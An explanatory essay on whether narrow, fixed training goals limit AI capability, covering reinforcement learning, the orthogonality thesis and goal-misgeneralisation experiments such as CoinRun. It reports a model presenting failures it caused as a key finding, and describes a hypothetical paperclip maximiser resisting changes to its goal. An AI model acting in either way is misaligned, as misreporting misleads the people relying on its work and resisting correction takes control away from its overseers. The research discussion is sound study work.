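# Do narrow, fixed goals limit general capability? Evidence from trained AI systems

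## Background: training, goals and the orthogonality thesis

Developers train most AI systems by choosing a quantity to score, such as games won or words correctly predicted, and adjusting the system to improve the score. That quantity is the *training objective*. Researchers disagree about whether a system trained on one narrow, unchanging objective is less generally capable than one trained on broad or changeable objectives. The answer bears on the orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of AI that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

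Chess engines show why someone might expect a narrow goal to limit ability. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts or explain a tax form. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it as an example of a machine that is smart in only one narrow domain (Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). A present-day chatbot can explain a tax form, translate a letter, repair a computer program and play some chess. But the two systems differ in more than their goals. A chess engine deals only with board positions, while a chatbot has learned from trillions of words on a wide range of subjects, using far more computing power. A fair test has to separate the effect of the goal from the effects of the data, the environment and the compute.

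### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An *agent*, the system that acts, meets an *environment*, which is everything it acts upon, and the two affect each other step by step. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis, sets out the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states in which the environment can be;
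- a set of actions open to the agent;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- a reward function, which returns a number for each such step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which fixes how much later rewards count.

The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to turn observations into actions. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

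Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, the opening of a course on training language models, gives a thermostat as a simple case. The state is the temperature of the room, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is positive when the room is near the target. One possible policy is to switch the heater on whenever the temperature is below 70°F and off otherwise. The quantity to maximise is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

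$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over runs under that policy.

Over three steps, the discounted sum of rewards is $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2$. If a policy heats a room at once, it might receive a reward of −0.5 for the fuel it uses, then 1 for each of the next two steps because the room stays comfortable. With $\gamma=0.9$, its discounted sum is −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.21, while a policy that never heats scores 0. With $\gamma=0$, only the first step counts, so heating scores −0.5 and never heating scores higher, at 0. The discount factor therefore determines whether training favours a policy that accepts a loss now for a gain later.

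Developers who use this method specify the result and leave the means to training. Ding describes this as telling the agent what to want instead of how to behave. "Want" is a loose term here, because the reward is a number that training uses, and the finished policy may steer towards something else in new situations. Ding also observes that a simple reward can give rise to a complicated strategy, since actions change later states, outcomes depend partly on chance, and other agents respond. "One point for a win, nothing otherwise" is a complete reward function for chess, so a short description of a goal is a poor guide to how much skill the goal requires.

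### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and produces an answer by predicting one token after another. In *pre-training*, developers show it enormous amounts of text and adjust it to predict each next token from the ones before. The training objective is to make this sum as small as possible:

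$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gave one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. By Lambert's figures, developers often train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and gather ten to twenty times as much data as they finally use.

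The resulting *base model* continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave the base model Llama 3.1 405B the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of both his terms and stopped.

That further training is called *fine-tuning*, and it usually takes much less data than pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers token by token, using the same kind of penalty as in pre-training.

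When a model is fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model is now the policy, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is usually treated as one action. The score can come from several sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the answer is right, as it can for a sum or a piece of code.

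RLHF normally adds a penalty for drifting away from the model that the developers started with:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. A strong penalty may preserve abilities that the model would lose if it were trained on the reward alone, so the penalty matters for any claim about what narrow training does to a model's other abilities.

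The training stages use very unequal amounts of data. By Lambert's count, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 100,000 human comparisons. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper that Lambert quotes, concluded that models acquire nearly all their knowledge and ability in pre-training and that later stages mostly select a format. Lambert presents this view as a reputation that RLHF acquired, and credits RLVR with improving performance on questions whose answers a program can check.

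A game-playing agent trained from scratch and a fine-tuned language model provide evidence about different questions. The game-playing agent can show whether a narrow goal is enough to build general ability. The language model already had broad ability before it was fine-tuned on a narrow goal, so it can show only whether the goal increases that ability, leaves it unchanged or reduces it.

### Measuring general capability

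*General capability* means success over a wide range of tasks, including tasks absent from training. Legg and Hutter (2007) similarly defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) used this definition and wrote that every AI system of the time fell short of humans, because none could achieve goals beyond a small domain such as Atari games, board games or driving. They did see a trend towards broader systems such as AlphaZero, which had reached the top level in several board games.

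Nobody can test a system in every environment, so researchers use stand-ins. One is the *held-out task*, which is kept out of training and used only for testing. For example, a robot arm trained to open drawers and press buttons might be tested on closing a window. Success is stronger evidence of general capability when the new task differs more from the training tasks. An agent that solves an unseen maze has done more than memorise a route, but if the maze has the same kinds of walls and doors as the training mazes, its success is weak evidence of ability outside mazes.

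Researchers usually measure a language model's general capability with a set of benchmarks, each consisting of questions and a marking scheme, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes several faults in such scores. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer trained on a public test, the wording of the prompt changes the result, and scores are noisy, so a small difference between two models may mean nothing. Averages can also hide specialisation. A model that goes from 60% on both mathematics and history to 90% on one and 30% on the other has the same average but is much more specialised. Benchmarks also cover only what their makers thought to include and could find a way to mark.

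Researchers can also measure how quickly a system learns by counting the examples or attempts it needs to reach a set score on a new task. Two agents may both fail at an unfamiliar game at first, but one may master it with a tenth of the practice the other needs. A test of immediate success would miss this difference. Language models allow a version of this measurement without further training, in which the tester puts a few worked examples into the prompt. This is called *few-shot prompting*, and OpenAI's GPT-3 made it widely known in 2020. The weakness of the measure is that a system may learn quickly because the "new" task resembles something in its training data. If the system does need further training, researchers have to supply a new objective, so the system that masters the task has no longer been trained on the original goal alone.

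Fixed goals make capability hard to test, even with better questions. A system can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because nothing leads it to attempt the task. An agent that pursued a single outcome, and could not be instructed to do otherwise, might leave an exam blank unless passing served that outcome, so a score of zero would not measure how well it could plan.

### The orthogonality thesis

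*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, whatever the ends may be. A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The paper states the orthogonality thesis as follows: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can ..." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like the axes of a graph, so a position on one does not fix the position on the other. In other words, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

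The "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold very complex motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also limits the claim to logical possibility, so it does not follow that someone who knew how to build a superintelligent agent could easily give it a goal of their choice.

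The standard illustration is the *paperclip maximiser*. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. The example uses paperclips because almost nobody would think them worth such effort. *Paperclip maximizer*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, defines it as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, counting each paperclip by how long it lasts. A thousand paperclips that last an hour are therefore worth the same as one that lasts a thousand hours. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls the paperclip maximiser a stock example of an AI agent with arbitrary and potentially dangerous final goals.

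Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the claim from a strong one. Both apply only to *tractable* goals, those an agent could feasibly work out how to pursue. To test whether a goal is tractable, the article imagines rich aliens offering a person a million dollars for every paperclip. The person would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips a plan would yield, or searching for a plan that yields many, so the goal is tractable. Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd is not tractable, because the goal contradicts itself.

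The *weak orthogonality thesis* holds that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it with high intelligence. It implies, for example, that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, though its design may be strange or wasteful. The thesis does not require every design to accept every goal. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can pursue only goals defined directly on its own sensory input, such as a reward signal.

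The *strong orthogonality thesis* is the further claim that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal itself. If $U$ is a function that scores outcomes, the agent's only hard problem is working out which policies lead to high values of $U$. It needs no extra complication and no blind spot about its own reasoning. The strong form would be false if, for example, a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only through a defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and that also made it less intelligent than a mind that made paperclips for pay. It would also count against the thesis if keeping the goal over time, or building successors that share it, were especially difficult.

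It is less settled how closely a paperclip maximiser must match other agents for the thesis to be true. In the comments under the article, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano compared their readings. Yudkowsky would have counted the thesis true if a paperclip maximiser could think, for example, 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources, and be about equal in technology. Christiano had taken it to require that the gap in efficiency shrink towards zero as systems grow more sophisticated.

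Neither form of the orthogonality thesis addresses what engineers can build. The online essay *The orthogonality question is an engineering question* therefore starts with a particular goal and examines whether practicable training can produce a general intelligence that has it. Experiments can bear on that question, which is how the successes and failures of trained systems became evidence in a debate about possible minds.

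## What makes a goal narrow and what makes it fixed

*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* gives a provisional no as its answer. Chess engines model nothing outside the 64 squares and protein-folding models only fold proteins, and the essay counts each such failure as evidence, usually weak, that a narrow training signal is too poor to produce general ability. But a chess engine has a very small world as well as a narrow goal, and either could explain why it learns only chess. The phrase "narrow, fixed goal" runs together four properties, and a system can have some of them without the rest:

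- **Scope of the score:** how much of what happens counts. A reward for winning at chess ignores style, speed and everything off the board.
- **Variety of situations:** how much the circumstances differ in which the system has to earn its score.
- **Change at run time:** whether a user can give the finished system a different goal through an instruction or other input.
- **Change during training:** whether developers replace one objective with another while the system is still learning.

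A goal is *narrow* if its score has a small scope, and *fixed* if no input can change it at run time. The systems that people compare usually also differ in the variety of situations they face and in their training history, but these are not features of the goal.

### Six cases

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, has about as narrow a goal as a system can have. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes its reward as 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The goal is also fixed, since the reward stayed the same throughout training and users cannot instruct the program to play for a draw. DeepMind applied the same method to each game, but the resulting abilities differed. In Go the program learned to balance influence against territory, while in chess it learned about king safety and the mobility of pieces. The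 goal in both was to win, so the difference in ability came from the game.

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. During training, it is scored mainly on how close its predictions come to the shapes measured in laboratories. The proteins vary greatly, but predicting their shapes is one type of problem.

It is useful to call a goal fixed if changing the input, with the situation otherwise the same, never changes which outcome earns the reward. AlphaZero's goal in chess is fixed by this test. The goal of a robot that follows instructions is not, because a user can ask it to close a drawer and then to fetch a cup. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar agent in a simulated grid world called Banyan. The agent sees the whole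 map and a description of an object, and receives +1 when it has made that object by carrying, combining and transforming others. Its goal is not fixed either, because a different description changes which object earns the reward. If "make whatever the description names" counted as a fixed goal, every system would have one, and the term would not distinguish between them.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) combines one narrow, fixed goal with a huge variety of situations. Its program generates tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. Every puzzle contains a green shape and a blue shape, and the agent receives +1 if they touch and −1 if the green shape touches a red one. Achieving this goal can mean landing a spacecraft in one puzzle and walking or playing pinball in another. The agent also receives a small bonus at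 each step, $\kappa(d_t-d_{t+1})$, where $d_t$ is the distance between green and blue and $\kappa$ is a constant. Without discounting, the bonuses over a run sum to $\kappa(d_0-d_T)$, so they depend only on the first and last distances and mostly reward the same goal.

The paperclip maximiser is hypothetical, and nobody has specified how it would be trained. Its only goal is to make paperclips, and it would resist any change to that goal, but it acts in the whole world. That makes it more like the Kinetix agent than a chess engine, so the fact that a chess engine can only play chess is poor evidence about the maximiser's capabilities.

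| System | What the score counts | Situations | Can an input change the goal? | Does the objective change during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Win or loss | Positions in one game | No | No |
| AlphaFold | Closeness to the measured shape | Many proteins, one type of problem | No | Very little |
| Language model in pre-training | Probability given to the next token | Text on almost every subject | The scoring rule, no; the task, yes, through the prompt | No, until fine-tuning begins |
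| Instruction-following robot | Success at the task in the instruction | Often one room or tabletop | Yes | Depends on the developer |
| Kinetix agent | Green touches blue and avoids red | Tens of millions of physics puzzles | No | No |
| Paperclip maximiser | Paperclips, and how long they last | The whole world | No | Unspecified |

### Next-token prediction

The language model is the hardest of these to classify. Its penalty in pre-training depends only on the probability it gave to each next token, not on whether the text is true or useful. This objective is as narrow as AlphaZero's if judged by its formula.

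But the next token depends on what the text is about. Some knowledge of chess helps in predicting the next move in the record of a game, and working out what a computer program is for helps in predicting its last line. Suppose a document contains "37 + 48 =" and the next token is "85". A model that can predict only that the answer has two digits might spread its probability evenly over all 90 two-digit numbers, for a penalty of $\log 90$, or about 4.5. A model that can add, and gives "85" a probability of 0.99, has a penalty of about 0.01. If one token in a million is the answer to such a sum, learning to add lowers the average penalty by less than 0.000005. But 10 trillion tokens of training text contain ten million of these sums, and each one pushes the model slightly towards adding correctly.

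The same reasoning applies to any skill that helps predict some part of the text. The pressure to learn the skill depends on how often it helps and by how much. If developers trained a model only on weather reports, the formula would be the same, but the model would learn about weather reports. How broad a language model's abilities are therefore depends a great deal on how varied its training text is.

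Silver and colleagues accept that the single objective of predicting text has worked well. It led to progress in grammar, sentiment analysis, summarisation and dialogue, which researchers had often treated as separate problems. GPT-3 is fairly clean evidence, since OpenAI trained it only to predict text. When given a few examples in its prompt, it could translate sentences and add two-digit numbers. A fixed training objective therefore produced a system that users could set to different tasks at run time. This is probably because human writing contains many requests that are then fulfilled, as in exam papers with model answers or forum questions with replies.

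GPT-3 is a poor stand-in for a paperclip maximiser. During pre-training, a model's predictions have no effect on the text that follows, so it never has to act to bring about an outcome. People with many different aims wrote that text, and predicting it well requires taking account of those aims. A model trained on one scoring rule can therefore be broadly capable when its data reflect many goals. This does not settle whether a system that itself pursues a single goal can be as capable.

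### What present models can do, and what later training adds

Systems first trained to predict the next token now do original mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs checked it.

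Models' abilities have also spread beyond text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. *The orthogonality question is an engineering question* described language models as poor at understanding images and at acting in physical environments. Progress in computer use has made much of the first criticism outdated, though filling in a form on a screen is very different from handling a real drawer.

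The same models are uneven at real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on an October round with slightly older models, in which the leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that takes judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. On the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects,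 the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026).

It is hard to establish how much of this ability comes from pre-training. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and there seems to be no public breakdown of their shares for any of the strongest models. Two observations suggest that the later stages matter a good deal. First, models that start from the same kind of objective end up with different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Differences in data or size could explain some of that. Second, the most striking results are in fields where a program can check the answer, as Lean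 does for a proof, and those fields suit RLVR. We would expect this pattern if RLVR added a lot, but also if well-defined problems were simply easier for these systems.

The models of 2026 are therefore strong evidence that training can begin with one narrow objective and end in broad capability. They are weaker evidence that the initial objective was enough to produce that capability, because developers changed the objective during training and added instructions at run time.

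### "Reward is enough"

Silver and colleagues made the most ambitious case that one simple goal can produce general intelligence. Their claim concerns the abilities an agent acquires while pursuing a goal, whereas the older *reward hypothesis* holds that a reward signal can represent any goal. They argue that the natural world is so complicated that doing well in it, by almost any measure, takes many abilities. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to store them, remember the places and mislead rivals about them. An agent that gets close to the maximum reward in such a world must therefore have those abilities, whether or not anyone rewarded them separately.

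"Reward is enough" suggests that the choice of reward may matter little. It describes an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, the agent might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, invent machinery and found a company. Similarly, a squirrel that maximised survival time would need much the same skills as one that maximised food. The paper concludes that "the ability to generate intelligence may often be orthogonal to the goal". The pebble collector resembles the paperclip maximiser, and here it illustrates how a trivial goal could lead to general intelligence.

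The last and weakest step is the conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents, placed in rich environments, will in practice acquire these abilities. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee of how much experience this would take, and they acknowledge that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. An early pebble-collecting agent would pick up whatever lay nearby, and the argument doesn't show that small improvements lead from there to founding a company. It establishes what the best possible pebble collector could do, but not whether training would ever find it, and the engineering version of the orthogonality thesis depends on whether training would.

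An article in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis so vague that it was almost meaningless, and complained that its proponents offered no specific evidence beyond solutions that happen to fit it. The criticism has some merit, because if an agent with a simple reward fails to become general, a defender can always reply that its environment was not rich enough. To test the thesis, researchers would need to measure how rich an environment is without looking at what agents learned there.

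### The case against a single reward

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object more specifically to *scalar* reward, which is a single number. They think an intelligent agent needs a *vector* reward, a list with one number for each objective, such as food, safety and company. They concede that a scalar reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and the beginnings of language. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains even knowledge or imitation.

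Silver and colleagues suggested that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues disagree, partly because maximizing a weighted sum cannot select every reasonable compromise. Suppose a delivery robot has three possible policies. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for care, and a balanced policy scores 4 for each. With a weight of $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on care, the totals are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. Whatever the weight, one of the two extreme policies scores at least 5, so the balanced policy never wins. Yet an owner who wanted the lower of the two scores to be as high as possible would choose the balanced policy.

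The example is sound, but the problem comes from adding the two scores. A developer could instead reward the robot at the end of each delivery with the lower score, which is also a single number, and training would then favour the balanced policy. Vamplew and colleagues also observe that no scalar can represent a *lexicographic* preference, in which the smallest gain in one objective outweighs any gain in another. That is true when outcomes vary continuously, but a developer can number any finite list of outcomes in order of preference. Both points show that developers may struggle to express what they want as one number, but not that an agent rewarded with one number must lack ability.

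Their argument about adaptation is more relevant here. They write that an agent that has observed only its present reward has no basis for changing its behaviour if the reward changes significantly. An agent with a vector reward can learn about every component, including those that currently count for little, and change its behaviour almost immediately. Suppose the agent in the pebble example receives separate numbers for pebbles, shells and driftwood. It can learn where shells collect while it is still gathering pebbles, so it has a head start when somebody asks for shells.

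An agent trained on a single goal can have some basis for adapting to a new one. A pebble collector that had learned about tides and vehicles would still know about them when shells began to count, and would mainly have to discover that shells now mattered. But it might have learned to ignore shells because they never affected its reward, in which case it would have to learn about them from scratch. How much a single-goal agent learns beyond what its goal requires is an empirical question.

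The two papers also use "generality" differently. Silver and colleagues describe an agent that can handle whatever happens in one complex environment while pursuing a single reward. By that standard, an agent whose only goal is to collect pebbles is already generally intelligent if it can found a company to do so. For Vamplew and colleagues, generality depends on whether the agent could take up a new goal. An agent could do very well by the first standard and still do badly by the second, which is closer to general capability.

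Both sides cite animals as evidence. Evolution selects for a single objective, reproductive success, but an animal has hunger, thirst, pain and social attachment, which work on different time scales. An animal must respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours or days. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that no single objective governs the animal. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent's internal reward may differ from the goal of the process that designed it, so the biology is consistent with both accounts and cannot show which is right.

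Trained systems do not settle the question either. AlphaZero shows that a win-or-lose reward can produce many skills within a game, but Silver and colleagues describe such examples as far narrower than the environments that animals face. Language models are evidence against the claim that training on a single number rules out flexibility, because pre-training minimises a single number and the finished model can switch tasks on request. But the training text supplied the varied goals that Vamplew and colleagues say an agent needs, so their position still holds in a modified form, in which the variety is necessary but may come from the data instead of the reward.

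### What a fair experiment has to do

In each of these comparisons, the goal changes together with something else. Let $C(G,E,D,K)$ stand for the general capability of a system that developers train with goals $G$, in environment $E$, on data $D$, with an amount of compute $K$. A comparison between a chess engine and a chatbot changes all four. The effect of the goals alone is

$$\Delta=C(G_{\text{many}},E,D,K)-C(G_{\text{one}},E,D,K)$$

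where the two systems share the same environment, data and compute. If $\Delta$ is large and positive, a single goal limits capability. If it is near zero, the limits of chess engines come from something other than their goal.

It is hard to hold the data constant in reinforcement learning, because an agent's actions determine what it observes. An agent that has to fetch shells as well as pebbles will visit more of the beach than one that fetches only pebbles. Researchers can train both agents on the same recorded experience if they want to isolate how the goals affect what the agents learn from it. If they also want to include the effect of wider exploration, they can give both agents the same number of steps and let each explore for itself.

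A fixed-goal agent will fail any test that depends on an instruction, whatever it knows. A better test trains both agents further on the new task for the same short period and counts how many attempts each needs to learn it.

These requirements give a standard for judging the studies of trained systems:

1. The systems compared start from the same model or the same random state, and have the same environment, compute and either the same data or the same number of steps.
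2. Only the goals differ. The many-goal system does not also get more maps, more objects or an easier sequence of lessons.
3. The test uses held-out tasks, and both systems have a fair way of finding out what each task is.
4. The researchers repeat the comparison at several levels of compute, since a single-goal system that lags early on might catch up later.

Banyan comes close to meeting the second requirement. Seth and colleagues can vary the map layout, the objects and the recipe structure independently, while keeping the rules for combining objects the same. More variety in any of the three reduced the drop in success when agents moved to new tasks, but only variety in recipe structure clearly improved how well agents still did on the old tasks afterwards. Varying everything at once would have hidden this difference. But Banyan does not isolate the goal, because a new set of objects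 changes both what the agent has to make and what it finds on the map. To isolate the goal, an experimenter would have to leave the same wood, stone and clay in the same places, and reward one agent only for making an axe and the other for making whichever of several products the description named.

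## The goal a system is trained on and the goal it learns

An agent rewarded only for making axes may not learn axe-making as its goal. If axes always came from one corner of the map during training, the goal of going to that corner might have earned just as much reward. A system's *learned goal* is what its behaviour steers towards in new situations. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system stays competent in new situations but steers towards something other than its training objective. This complicates the case against narrow goals, because people usually call a system's goal narrow based only on its training objective.

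### CoinRun

The first clear demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to run from left to right, past enemies and obstacles, to a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so it could not just memorise a route. But in every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

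The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles and reached the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that ignores the coin still often touches it, because the coin may lie in its path. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59% figure might have concluded that the agent was pursuing coins, though not very well.

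Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the fault, and doing it in more levels helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training agents with coins spread over the last fifth of the level. These agents learned to collect coins anywhere. Training on 100,000 different levels had not prevented the fault, so the levels had to vary in the coin's position, the one respect that separated the two goals. The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region near the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

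In CoinRun, the agent still navigated well but pursued the wrong goal. This modestly supports the idea that skill and goals are separable, as the orthogonality thesis requires, because the same running and jumping would serve the intended goal or the learned one. But both goals required identical behaviour in training, so the experiment provides little evidence about goals that differ greatly. An agent that has only ever run to the right may also be bad at turning back for a coin it has passed.

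### How a wrong goal survives training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can leave such a fault in place. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner scores at least 0.99 on average. Training rarely reaches the exact maximum, and if it stops within 0.01 of a perfect score, it may produce this agent. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the same agent may score close to 0.

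Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the two goals require different behaviour. Total reward ranges from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ is how far below the maximum it may be when training stops. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can earn enough reward for training to stop. Whether this happens depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

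Their remedy uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's actual score. The corner-seeking agent has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and up to 1 when it is elsewhere. A training program that keeps choosing the levels with the highest regret will keep choosing levels with the cheese outside the corner until the agent learns to follow it. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst regret is close to the minimum cannot misgeneralise badly on any mixture of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind misgeneralised less than training on randomly chosen levels, though some still misgeneralised at times. The remedy also requires that developers can generate the levels that reveal a wrong goal and score them correctly.

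Sometimes the same policies are best for both goals throughout training. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that training may then produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal, if the procedure guarantees only that the agent is capable and gets the best possible training score. More training of the same kind cannot rule this out, because pursuing either goal earns the same reward.

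### Inferring a goal from behaviour

To identify a learned goal, researchers propose several candidates and then find a situation in which they would lead to different actions. The CoinRun agent's goal might have been to go right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Judged by its behaviour, its goal was to go right. However, the *critic*, a second network used in training to estimate future reward, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, so the two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin.

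An agent's behaviour does not always show whether it has learned the wrong goal. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fitted both goals, so this is misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects.

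Behaviour in a new situation also depends on what the agent believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise an average outcome. They construct two models of how treatment, blood pressure and outcome affect one another, both of which fit everything an observer could see during training. But if a second drug fixes the patient's blood pressure, the average outcomes for the two treatments are 0.2 and 0.8 under the first model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the second. Two systems with the same goal and the same past behaviour could therefore make opposite choices, so an odd choice may reflect a mistaken belief about the world rather than an unexpected goal. Bellot and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, past behaviour can still rule out some choices.

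### Maze agents with a training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied learned goals in many more agents. Each agent moved through 8×8 mazes and received a reward of +1 for reaching an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for every other step. The researchers trained one agent on each of twelve objects (three colours by four shapes), then trained copies of each agent on each of eight objects as a second goal. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

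They then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. The objects included a new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent had 100 runs with each pair. Training had not rewarded any particular choice between two objects, so the agents might have behaved erratically.

To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the predicted probability that the agent chooses $A$ is

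$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

Suppose an agent has a score of 300 for a red cross, 100 for a blue cross and 0 for a green ring. The model predicts that the agent will choose the red cross over the blue one 76% of the time, because their scores differ by 200, and the blue cross over the ring 64% of the time, because theirs differ by 100. The red cross and the ring differ by 300, so the model must also predict that the agent will choose the red cross over the ring 85% of the time. If the agent usually chose the ring instead, no set of scores could fit all three results.

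The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. This figure excludes near-ties, which are the hardest to predict. It is also an average over a larger group of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. Even so, it shows that most of the choices were consistent.

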